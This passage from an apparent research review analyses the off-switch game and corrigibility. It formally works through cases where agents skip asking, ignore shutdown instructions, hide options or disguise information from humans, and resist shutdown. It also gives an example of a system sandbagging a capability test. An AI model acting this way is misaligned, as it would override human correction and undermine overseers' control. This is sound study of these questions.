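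The theorem also assumes that the agent is already trying to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. If an agent is uncertain about some other goal, and the human's choices provide no evidence about that goal, its uncertainty gives it no reason to wait for the human.

### The older theorem about free information

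Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in decision theory that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can estimate its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so the puzzle is why the gambler should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good showed that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing, and expects to do better unless the same choice is best whatever the observation shows.

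The proof resembles the argument for waiting. Let $g(k, j)$ be the probability of observing result $k$ multiplied by the expected utility of then choosing option $j$. An agent that observes first can pick the best option for each result, while one that chooses now must pick a single option for all of them:

$$\sum_k \max_j\, g(k,j) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

In the off-switch example, the result is the human's answer. Acting contributes 7 to the total if the answer is "go ahead" and −3 if it is "stop". Being off contributes 0 in both cases. An agent that hears the answer first can act after "go ahead" and be off after "stop", for a total of 7 + 0 = 7. If it has to choose before hearing the answer, it can get at most 7 − 3 = 4, by acting.

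Others found the result before Good. Torsell reports that Frank Ramsey proved a version but never published it, that Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and that Leonard Savage gave a proof in 1954.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies assumptions the proof leaves unstated. One is that observing doesn't change anything relevant. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Another is that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to refuse the experiment, even if it is free.

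### Two restatements of the game

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original analysis isn't fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make mistakes. They instead represent a fallible human as a rational player with a random goal, who maximises $U$ with some probability and otherwise minimises it. Since the action can also be good or bad, there are four possible games. The players' interests coincide in two of them and are directly opposed in the other two.

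Wängberg and colleagues also wanted to avoid assuming a normal distribution for $U$ and a particular pattern of human error. They calculate the value of waiting from five numbers:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{wait}] = p_+\, r_+\, u_+ \;+\; (1-p_+)(1 - r_-)\, u_-.$$

Here $p_+$ is the probability that the action is good, and $u_+$ and $u_-$ are its average values when it is good and when it is bad. The human chooses correctly with probability $r_+$ when it is good and $r_-$ when it is bad. In the example with a rational human, this gives $0.7 \times 1 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 \times (-10) = 7$. (The printed theorem has $r_-$ instead of $1 - r_-$, which would give 4, but the proof has the correct term.)

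For a rational human, the formula adds nothing to the original theorem, which already allows any prior. For a fallible human, the five numbers are enough only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good a good action is or how bad a bad one is. Suppose that good actions are worth 1 or 19 equally often, and that the human approves those worth 19 but wrongly rejects those worth 1. The human is right half the time and the average value is 10, so the formula gives an average of 5 per good action. The true average is 9.5, because the human rejects only the actions worth 1.

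In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticise the 2017 version for two other reasons. They find it unrealistic to model a fallible human as minimising their own utility, and they point out that the agent never learns the human's preferences from behaviour. In their version, the human first sends the agent a set of choices between pairs of options. In their risotto example, the human prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and 7 to 5. The agent uses such choices to form a probability distribution over the human's possible tastes, then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, keep the old one or leave the decision to the human. A fallible human often confuses recipes they like almost equally, but rarely confuses very different ones.

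Benavoli and colleagues prove the following about leaving the decision to the human:

| | Agent is uncertain about the human's utility | Agent is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Always optimal | As good as the best alternative |
| Human who makes mistakes | Depends on the numbers | Never optimal |

The first row restates the original theorem, except that the agent's uncertainty is now what remains after it has learned from the human's choices. In the original game, the agent's belief was given.

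Benavoli and colleagues also prove that the human has no reason to send a dishonest message, because the human and the agent share a payoff. This doesn't hold in every assistance game. In the office-supplies game, the human with $\theta = 0.49$ did better by hiding a slight preference for staples.

Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned the human's tastes from 30 error-prone choices. Agents that kept a probability distribution over those tastes sometimes deferred, while an agent that used only its best estimate never did. The researchers compare this second agent to an ordinary neural network and advise against models that don't measure their own uncertainty. The simulations agree with the table, but they aren't evidence against neural networks in general. The second agent never deferred because it treated its estimate as exact, and a designer can add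 a measure of uncertainty to a neural network.

### Could the agent prefer not to know?

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth doubts that the theorem will apply to real AI agents. Neth first argues that an agent may not value learning, because it may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. For example, designers might build an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such an agent can rationally avoid free evidence because the evidence might be misleading. An agent that uses a range of probabilities where it can't justify a single one may avoid evidence too. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) discusses the conflict between allowing such imprecise beliefs and holding that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.

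An agent may also doubt that it will update correctly. Neth (2023) showed in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can require an agent with such doubts to reject free and relevant information. Neth expects advanced AI agents to have these doubts, because exact Bayesian updating is often computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

These arguments barely apply to the original game with a rational human. Waiting then yields $\max(U, 0)$, which is at least as good as acting or switching itself off for every value of $U$, not only on average. So even an agent that cares mostly about the worst case or has imprecise beliefs has no reason to prefer either alternative. A rational human's answer is never misleading. The agent's ability to update doesn't matter either, because the human's choice takes effect automatically and leaves the agent nothing to decide.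 Neth acknowledges in a footnote that information aversion is a problem only if the agent makes its own choice after hearing the answer.

In that case, doubts about updating can be decisive. Suppose the agent in the +10/−10 example thinks there is a probability $q$ that it will take "stop" for "go ahead" and the reverse. Waiting is then worth

$$7(1-q) - 3q = 7 - 10q,$$

so the agent prefers to act if $q$ is above 0.3. A designer can remove this risk by connecting the switch directly to the power supply, so that the agent doesn't have to interpret a message. But the agent must still have a reason to leave the connection in place, which is the decision that the off-switch game describes.

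### Could the human's answer be misleading?

Neth's second objection is more damaging. The theorem assumes that the human's choice always matches their preferences, but the agent might mishear the answer, or the human might be lying or deceiving themselves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* identifies another source of error. People who must choose between options they can't compare may choose at random, and so give different answers at different times.

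In Neth's example, the agent believes that booking an expensive hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to the human, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. With a perfectly reliable answer, asking is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. If the answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\epsilon.$$

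The agent therefore books without asking if it thinks that the answer is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time.

The threshold is so low because the agent has little to lose. Write $G$ for the expected benefit of the action, $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and $L$ for its expected harm, $\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$. If acting is better than switching off, the agent prefers to wait only when

$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

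The threshold is 0.5/41 for the hotel and 3/10 in the +10/−10 example, so the agent in the second example would still wait for a human who was wrong a quarter of the time. The threshold approaches zero as $L$ does. Neth concludes that for any error rate above zero, some agent will be confident enough not to ask.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, even though the agent in Neth's example meets all of its conditions. Neth explains that deferring is not the same as learning. An agent that defers has to do what the human decides, whereas Good's theorem assumes that the agent can hear the answer and then choose for itself. Suppose the answer is wrong 2 percent of the time. After hearing "stop", the agent would still think there was about a 16 percent chance that the human wanted the hotel. Since the hotel's value could be anywhere from −10 to 90, booking would have an expected value of about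 2.8, so the agent would book it anyway. Listening is therefore worth 40, the same as not listening, while deferring is worth only 39.7, which gives the agent a reason to ignore the answer.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the agent assume that the human's answers are never misleading. Neth thinks such an agent would do much worse at tasks that require an accurate model of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

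Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior is right not to defer if the human is likely to be mistaken. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people when designers can't specify the right reward function, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth takes a more serious example from Russell, in which the agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent is confident enough that people would approve, it goes ahead without asking.

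Whether it asks depends heavily on how bad it thinks an orange sky could be. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the plan is worth 10, and thinks that the human's answer is wrong 2 percent of the time:

| If people mind, the plan is worth | Act | Switch itself off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.7 |
| −1,000 | −0.1 | 0 | 9.5 |

An agent that believes the first row is correct will turn the sky orange without asking, while one that believes the second is correct will ask first. If the second row is correct, the agent that didn't ask is mistaken about something it could have learned from the human's answer.

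## Does deference survive human error, private information, repetition and cost?

An agent might turn the sky orange without asking because its prior is wrong and it underestimates how much people would mind. But an agent can also have reason not to wait when its model is entirely correct. The theorem in favour of waiting assumes that the human never errs, knows everything the agent knows, answers only once and doesn't mind being asked. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent that correctly maximises the human's expected payoff may stop deferring.

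### How reliable does the human have to be?

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong choice with a known probability $e$. If the agent waits, the human approves a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$. Waiting is therefore worth

$$10\,p(1-e) - 10\,(1-p)\,e = 10\,(p - e).$$

Acting is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting beats switching off when $e < p$. It beats acting when $p - e > 2p - 1$, which means $e < 1-p$. So waiting is best only if

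$$e < \min(p,\; 1-p).$$

The right side is the agent's error rate. An agent that decides alone acts if $p$ is above one half and switches itself off if $p$ is below, and either way it is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. It therefore defers exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. The human's error rate must be below 30 percent when $p = 0.7$, as found earlier, but below 1 percent when $p = 0.99$.

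This calculation treats both kinds of mistake alike, but Wängberg and colleagues allow different error rates for good and bad actions. With $p = 0.7$ again, acting is worth 4. If the human sometimes stops good actions but never approves bad ones, waiting is worth more than acting only if they stop fewer than 3 in 7 of the good ones. If they sometimes approve bad actions but never stop good ones, waiting is worth more than acting unless they approve every bad action. An agent that leans towards acting therefore loses nothing by asking a human who errs only by approving bad actions, but it has reason to bypass one who stops too many good ones.

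### Mistakes in close cases

People are more likely to get a close decision wrong than an obvious one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a noisily rational human, who approves an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\pi^H(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta U}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between $U$ and 0, where a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable human. If $\beta$ is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99 percent of the time.

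The authors also assume that the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The value of waiting is the average of $U\pi^H(U)$, and for a normal distribution this splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\pi^H(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H(U)],$$

where $\dot\pi^H$ is the slope of $\pi^H$, or how much more likely the human is to approve the action if it gets slightly better. If $\mu$ is positive, the agent's alternative is to act, which is worth $\mu$. Subtracting this, and doing the same with 0 when $\mu$ is negative, gives the incentive to wait:

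$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because the human's choice depends on $U$. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if something unrelated to $U$, such as lightning, overruled it equally often.

Suppose $\mu = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. If $\sigma = 1$, the gain is about 0.18 and the loss 0.30, so the agent acts without asking. If $\sigma = 3$, the gain is 0.99 and the loss 0.39, so it waits. The human's reliability and the agent's best guess are the same in both cases, so the change is due to the agent's greater uncertainty. If $\mu$ is 0, the loss disappears and the agent waits even for a very unreliable human, because its best guess favours neither acting nor not acting.

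The paper's example of an agent that shouldn't defer to its passenger is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well.

Uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to wait, but making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent serving a population of customers, each of whom gave it a noisy estimate of what an action was worth to them. When the agent trusted the estimate too little, it was more willing to wait, but it chose worse actions to propose, so the customers benefited less. This loss grew with the number of actions available. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the actual reliability of the estimate.

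### Hearing an order and then deciding

In the off-switch game, an agent that waits has to accept the human's choice. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that hears an order and can then follow it or do something else. The human's preferences stay the same over many rounds, so each order is evidence about all the others.

Suppose the human wants either paperclips or staples, with equal probability, and gives the wrong order 20 percent of the time, independently in each round. They order paperclips twice and then staples. By Bayes' rule, the human wants paperclips with probability 0.8. An obedient agent makes staples in the third round and is probably wrong. An agent that uses all three orders makes paperclips. Over all possible sequences, the obedient agent is right 80 percent of the time in the third round, and the agent that uses all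 three orders is right 89.6 percent of the time. The second agent disobeys the third order in 16 percent of cases, and in four out of five of these the order was a mistake.

Milli and colleagues prove in general that an agent with correct beliefs that chooses the action with the highest expected reward never does worse in expectation, on any round, than one that always obeys. This follows because obeying is one of the options the agent chooses among. They also prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. As the agent learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are right. A less rational human gives noisier evidence, so the agent takes longer to improve on their orders but can eventually improve on them by more.

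The result is about averages under correct beliefs, and the paper doesn't use it to justify disobedience. It argues that a real agent's model of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. The long-term goal is agents that decide intelligently when to follow orders. A self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. For now, the paper recommends erring on the side of obedience. For example, an agent can obey every order for an initial period and still do as well in the long run. The paper also proposes using this period to test whether the agent's model is wrong.

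### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

A rational human can give the wrong answer because they lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give both players private observations. In the influence diagram, each player's private observation is an added chance node with an information link only to that player's decision.

In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The agent has code for the job and can tell whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

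| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, a human with version 1.0 expects the code to be worth −1 on average and stops it, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and lets it run. The average payoff is $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

When the code is legacy, both of these answers are wrong. The human stops the version that works and approves the version that fails. The agent can't tell which version the human has, but it knows that running legacy code without asking is worth 1 on average, while asking first is worth −0.5. So the best policy is to run legacy code without asking and to ask first when the code is modern. This raises the average to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The agent therefore gives the human no chance to stop it half the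 time, even though the human is perfectly rational and the agent wants only what the human wants.

The original theorem is a special case of a broader one. The agent can always wait without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, even if neither of them knows many other relevant things. The agent never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. The first condition held in the original game because the agent had no observations of its own. It is unlikely to hold when an agent reads thousands of pages for someone who sees only a summary.

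It seems to follow that informing the human should make the agent defer more. Garber and colleagues prove that better information for either player never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, but they also show that it can reduce deference. In a variant of the example, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
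| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A human who sees only the first digit of the version number stops all code on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves all code on 2.0. The agent then does best by always waiting for the human, which gives an average payoff of 1. A human who sees the full version number also approves code on 1.1, where type B works well. But type A does harm on 1.1 and some good on 1.0, where this human stops it, so the human's answers are now wrong for type A on both versions. The agent therefore runs type A without asking and waits only with type B. The human's extra information raises the average payoff to 4/3 but leaves the human with less control. If the agent had still always waited, the average would have been 7/6.

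Taking information away from the agent can also make it defer less, and so can letting the players talk. If the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always wait without loss. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can turn an agent that always waits into one that almost never does. The extra message lets the players coordinate on a better plan, which may require the agent to act alone.

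Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the agent's waiting implies. If the agent waits only when the code is modern, for example, this human does not infer from being asked that the code is modern. More information can still reduce deference, so the effect does not require players who interpret each other's moves. With such a human, more information can even lower the payoff, which gives the agent a reason to prefer that the human know less.

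*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* argues that avoiding shutdown can be a concern even when it maximises the human's payoff in the model, because that payoff may not include everything people care about. It leaves open how often its examples have counterparts in real life. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a separate reward for waiting that outweighs its reward for the task, so the agent always waits, whatever each player knows and however often the human errs. In the file-deletion game without messages, always waiting would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

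### Controlling what the human sees

An agent can leave the off switch alone and still influence the human's decision by choosing what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an agent that shares the human's goals would ever hide information. They say that an action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given the human more information.

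An agent without private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes. In one example, the agent tries to install software on a machine that keeps no log, and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the human should not run the experiment, and the payoff is 0. If the agent first turns logging on, the human can run the experiment only after a success, for an average payoff of 0.5. The agent therefore does better by revealing its failures, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward an agent for hiding error messages.

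An agent with private information can have a reason to interfere. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the agent knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and it can't send a message, but it can remove items from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whatever the human picks will work. Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what the human knows. To someone who knows the agent's policy, the shortened list is more informative than the full one, because it shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense, where the human takes the agent's whole policy into account. If the agent can explain itself freely, it never needs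 to remove anything, but they point out that explanations take the human's time and that the human may not understand them.

A second reason to interfere is to find out what the human wants. For example, someone choosing between two computers in a cluster cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. If both machines have ordinary processors, the choice reveals only the preferred brand. The agent can make one of them look like a graphics machine to learn which type the person prefers, which is the preference that matters for later decisions. This reason disappears if the human can state their preferences or chooses in a way meant to inform the agent.

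The third reason is that the human makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two options, one worthless and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. From the full manual, the human learns which option is better and by how much. From a summary, they learn only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational human with $\beta = 1$ chooses more reliably when the difference in value looks large. After reading the summary, they compare an expected 4 with 0 and earn 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, they earn 3.86 on average, because they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1. So the agent shows them the summary. This result depends on the Boltzmann model and was not tested on people in the paper.

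In simulations, a human chose one of five products, and the agent could hide some of them. Each could observe things about the products that the other couldn't. The more private information the agent had, the more products it was best to hide. But hiding a product also wasted what the human knew about it, so with a fairly rational human the best policy was to hide only some. If the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which effectively made the choice for them.

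Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. This defence is weak for deployed systems, since few users know the policy of the system they use. A user who doesn't know it would believe that the disguised computer had graphics chips. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere and let users override the interference. Interference is a problem for deference because a human who decides based on what the agent shows them has the last word only formally.

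### A hundred rounds

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, so an agent that switches off gives up nothing beyond that decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds and lets the agent choose what to do after it hears the human's answer, so an instruction to shut down no longer takes effect automatically.

In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions. The first is worth −1 each time and the second +1, but the agent doesn't know this. In the first round it proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent correctly infers that this action isn't worth taking. If it obeys, it earns 0. If it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second action, the human will approve, and the two of them can earn 1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds. If the second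 action were also bad, the human would refuse it and nothing would be lost. So the agent ignores the shutdown instruction, and it will keep doing so as long as it has another action left to propose.

The human has only two replies, so "shut down" can mean either "don't do this" or "don't do anything". Freedman and Gleave fix this problem by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent running. A rational human will then say "wait" if the agent could still do something useful and "shut down" only if it couldn't, so an agent told to shut down no longer has any reason to stay on.

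With this repair, the human must judge everything the agent might do later as well as the current proposal. If they overlook the second action, they will shut down an agent that could have earned 99. If the agent thinks they might have overlooked something, it again has a reason to stay on. Even a small doubt is enough, as long as further proposals carry no penalty and the human never approves a bad one.

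In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave raise a related problem with plans that cover many rounds. People find long plans harder to evaluate than single actions, so they make more mistakes, and an agent that knows this has more reason to disregard their answers. One workaround is to allow only plans in which the agent asks about each small step. A commenter doubted that small steps are safe to approve, since a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would not know what they were agreeing to. One of the authors shared the concern and said nobody has a general way to choose the right scale. "Make paperclips", "build a paperclip factory" and "bend this piece of wire" could all sound like single actions.

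### The price of asking

Asking about every small step is also expensive, because each question takes up the human's time and attention. Let $c$ be the cost of one question. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, the incentive to wait becomes

$$\Delta = 10\,\big(\min(p, 1-p) - e\big) - c.$$

Suppose the agent has 100 separate actions to take, each good with probability 0.95, and the human errs 2 percent of the time. Asking improves the expected result of each action by 0.3, so if answering a question reduces the human's utility by 0.5, the agent shouldn't ask. Acting alone gives an expected total of 900, while asking every time gives 880. On average, five of the 100 actions will do harm without the human having a chance to stop them, but the human would still prefer this to answering 100 questions.

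Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, asking each time whether it should shut off. It would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless. They find it unclear whether an agent that skips such questions counts as corrigible. In the original game, acting without asking was what an incorrigible agent did. But this agent still values the human's answers and shuts down when told to.

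### Are these failures mild?

Freedman and Gleave think many of the failures they describe may be mild. Their agents typically pause, wait for more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out a proposal the human has just rejected. The agent in the 100-round game drops the harmful action, though it doesn't shut down. They therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and call for research on how much corrigibility is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

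Their description fits the 100-round game better than the other cases. An agent that thinks the human is likely to be wrong may do what they told it not to do, as Milli and colleagues' agent does when it makes paperclips after an order for staples. An agent acts before the human can object if it judges that the drawbacks of asking outweigh the benefits, or if it knows the human will misjudge legacy code. Whether these failures are mild depends on how bad the action could be, which the agent takes into account only as accurately as its model represents it. The commenter doubted that CIRL agents in general behave almost corrigibly, and one author replied that the claim was only about some of the behaviours in the post.

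Gleave goes further and doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable. An assistant that asks for approval before every minor action is corrigible, but Gleave would not want one and would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Gleave sees CIRL and corrigibility as two extremes. CIRL aims to maximise the human's reward, while corrigibility aims to avoid ever doing the wrong thing, even if the agent's model is mistaken. Gleave thinks that practical systems need some of both and that no good theory yet combines them.

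## What happens when the prior or the reward function is wrong?

Most of the agents in the previous section had a correct model and still had reasons not to wait. An agent with an incorrect model can bypass the human precisely when the human would have stopped it, and still calculate that it did the right thing.

### Two models that share one graph

An influence diagram becomes a complete model of a decision problem once it has functions and probabilities. To describe a mistaken agent, one needs two such models. $M$ describes the world as it is, and $\hat M$ describes the world as the agent believes it to be. The two can have the same nodes and arrows and differ only in the numbers. The agent chooses the policy that is best in its own model, while the human gets what that policy leads to in the real world:

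$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\hat M}[U \mid \pi], \qquad \text{human's expected payoff} = \mathbb{E}_{M}[U \mid \hat\pi].$$

An ordinary diagram treats the true model $M$ and the agent's believed model $\hat M$ as one. Everitt and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that a causal influence diagram models an agent that "knows" the framework it faces, because designers either built it for that framework or trained it there beforehand. They also define incentives relative to a single model in *Agent Incentives*. If $M$ has a response incentive on the human's instructions, an agent that knows $M$ will respond to them, but an agent that believes $\hat M$ may not.

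In the off-switch game, the agent's incentive to wait also depends on its belief about $U$, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume is the same as the distribution $U$ is drawn from. Suppose instead that an agent proposes many actions and believes that 99.5 percent of them are good, when in fact 70 percent are. Each action is worth +10 or −10, and the human who judges them is wrong 1 percent of the time.

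| | Expected value in the agent's model | Actual expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 9.9 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 9.85 | 6.9 |

The agent acts without asking because acting scores 0.05 higher than asking in its model. In reality, this loses 2.9 per action. The error comes entirely from the prior, since the graph and the agent's view of the human's reliability are both correct.

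The opposite error does much less damage here. If 99.5 percent of the actions are good and the agent believes only 70 percent are, it always waits, which loses 0.05 per action plus the human's time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, but they warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct.

Some extensions of influence diagrams represent agents' beliefs separately from reality. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) represents each agent's mental model as its own diagram and connects these diagrams in a network. Its solution distinguishes the strategy that is best given an agent's beliefs from what the agent actually does. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) uses one objective model and subjective models for the agents. The subjective models can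 include agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs.

In an example from Foxabbott and colleagues, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The human can see how capable the system is, and will deploy it only if it tells the truth. The system wants to be deployed, but it wrongly believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities, that the human can't see them, and that the human will deploy only a weak system. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be weak, and the human rejects it for lying. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that this outcome isn't an equilibrium in either the human's model or the system's, so an analyst who used only one of them would not predict it. Even the graphs of the two models differ, because the system's model lacks the information link from the system's capabilities to the human's decision.

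### A preference the agent has ruled out

An agent can correct many errors in its prior by watching the human, but it can't correct a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible preference by the probability of the human's actions given that preference, so a preference that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the human does.

Suppose an office worker may want paperclips, staples or nothing. In each round they say "paperclips", "staples" or "stop". They say the word that matches what they want 90 percent of the time, and each of the other two words 5 percent of the time. The designer never considered that someone might want nothing, so the agent's prior assigns probability one half to paperclips, one half to staples and zero to nothing.

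The human does want nothing, and says "stop" twenty times. Someone who wanted paperclips would be just as unlikely to say this as someone who wanted staples, so the agent's belief remains at one half for each. Then the human says "paperclips" by mistake. The agent's probability for paperclips rises to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.05} \approx 95\%.$$

It has learned nothing from twenty sincere instructions and a great deal from one slip.

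Even a very small prior on "nothing" would have prevented this. If the agent had given "nothing" a probability of one in a million, each "stop" would have multiplied its odds by 18. After five, the agent would have been 65 percent sure that the human wanted nothing, and after six, 97 percent sure.

This also happens to robots that learn from people. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), even methods that track uncertainty fail when the person's real objective isn't among the robot's hypotheses, because they compare the hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct. The paper proposes that the robot also measure how well its best hypothesis explains the person's behavior, and rely less on the person's input when the explanation is poor. In the office example, the agent could have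 detected that twenty slips in a row were extremely improbable under every hypothesis it considered.

Economists use a similar separation. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes a game by an objective part, the true environment, and a subjective part, the set of possibilities the players consider at the start. This set may not include the truth.

The prior covers only preferences that the parameter $\theta$ can express, so even a designer who tries to include every possible preference may leave some out when choosing the parameter. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance-game agent still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences, even if the model includes uncertainty as a parameter. It adds a more radical objection based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured against each other. If so, no "true utility function" exists,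 and every value of $\theta$ is wrong. The first objection doesn't depend on Berlin's view, since it requires only that the designer left something out.

An agent may therefore be very uncertain about the human's preferences and still have no reason to defer, if its uncertainty doesn't cover what it has wrong. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. It fights back when people try to shut it down, because although they know more about the colour than it does, nothing they could tell it about that would give it a reason to stop making paperclips.

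Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues made the same point in *Corrigibility* (2015), before CIRL or the off-switch game appeared. In their example, an agent maximises the "internal satisfaction" of all humans, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tries to stop the drugging by turning it off.

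### A sign error

In these examples, the agent's hypotheses don't include the true $\theta$. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that deference can fail even if they do include it and the prior is exactly right, because the reward function that uses $\theta$ can be wrong.

Carey adapts the game of orders that Milli and colleagues used, in which the human recommends an action and the agent decides whether to take it. The preference parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows its value. The agent chooses between a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$ and a safe one worth 1. The agent has this reward function with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a programmer has made a sign error and the agent maximises $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The error is independent of $\theta$, and the agent doesn't know that such an error is possible.

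| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, reward with the sign error | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The human should recommend the risky action if $\theta$ is 0 and the safe one if it is 1. The agent assumes that the human recommends an action at random less than 1 percent of the time and otherwise recommends the best one. An agent with the correct reward function treats a recommendation of the safe action as strong evidence that $\theta$ is 1, and takes that action.

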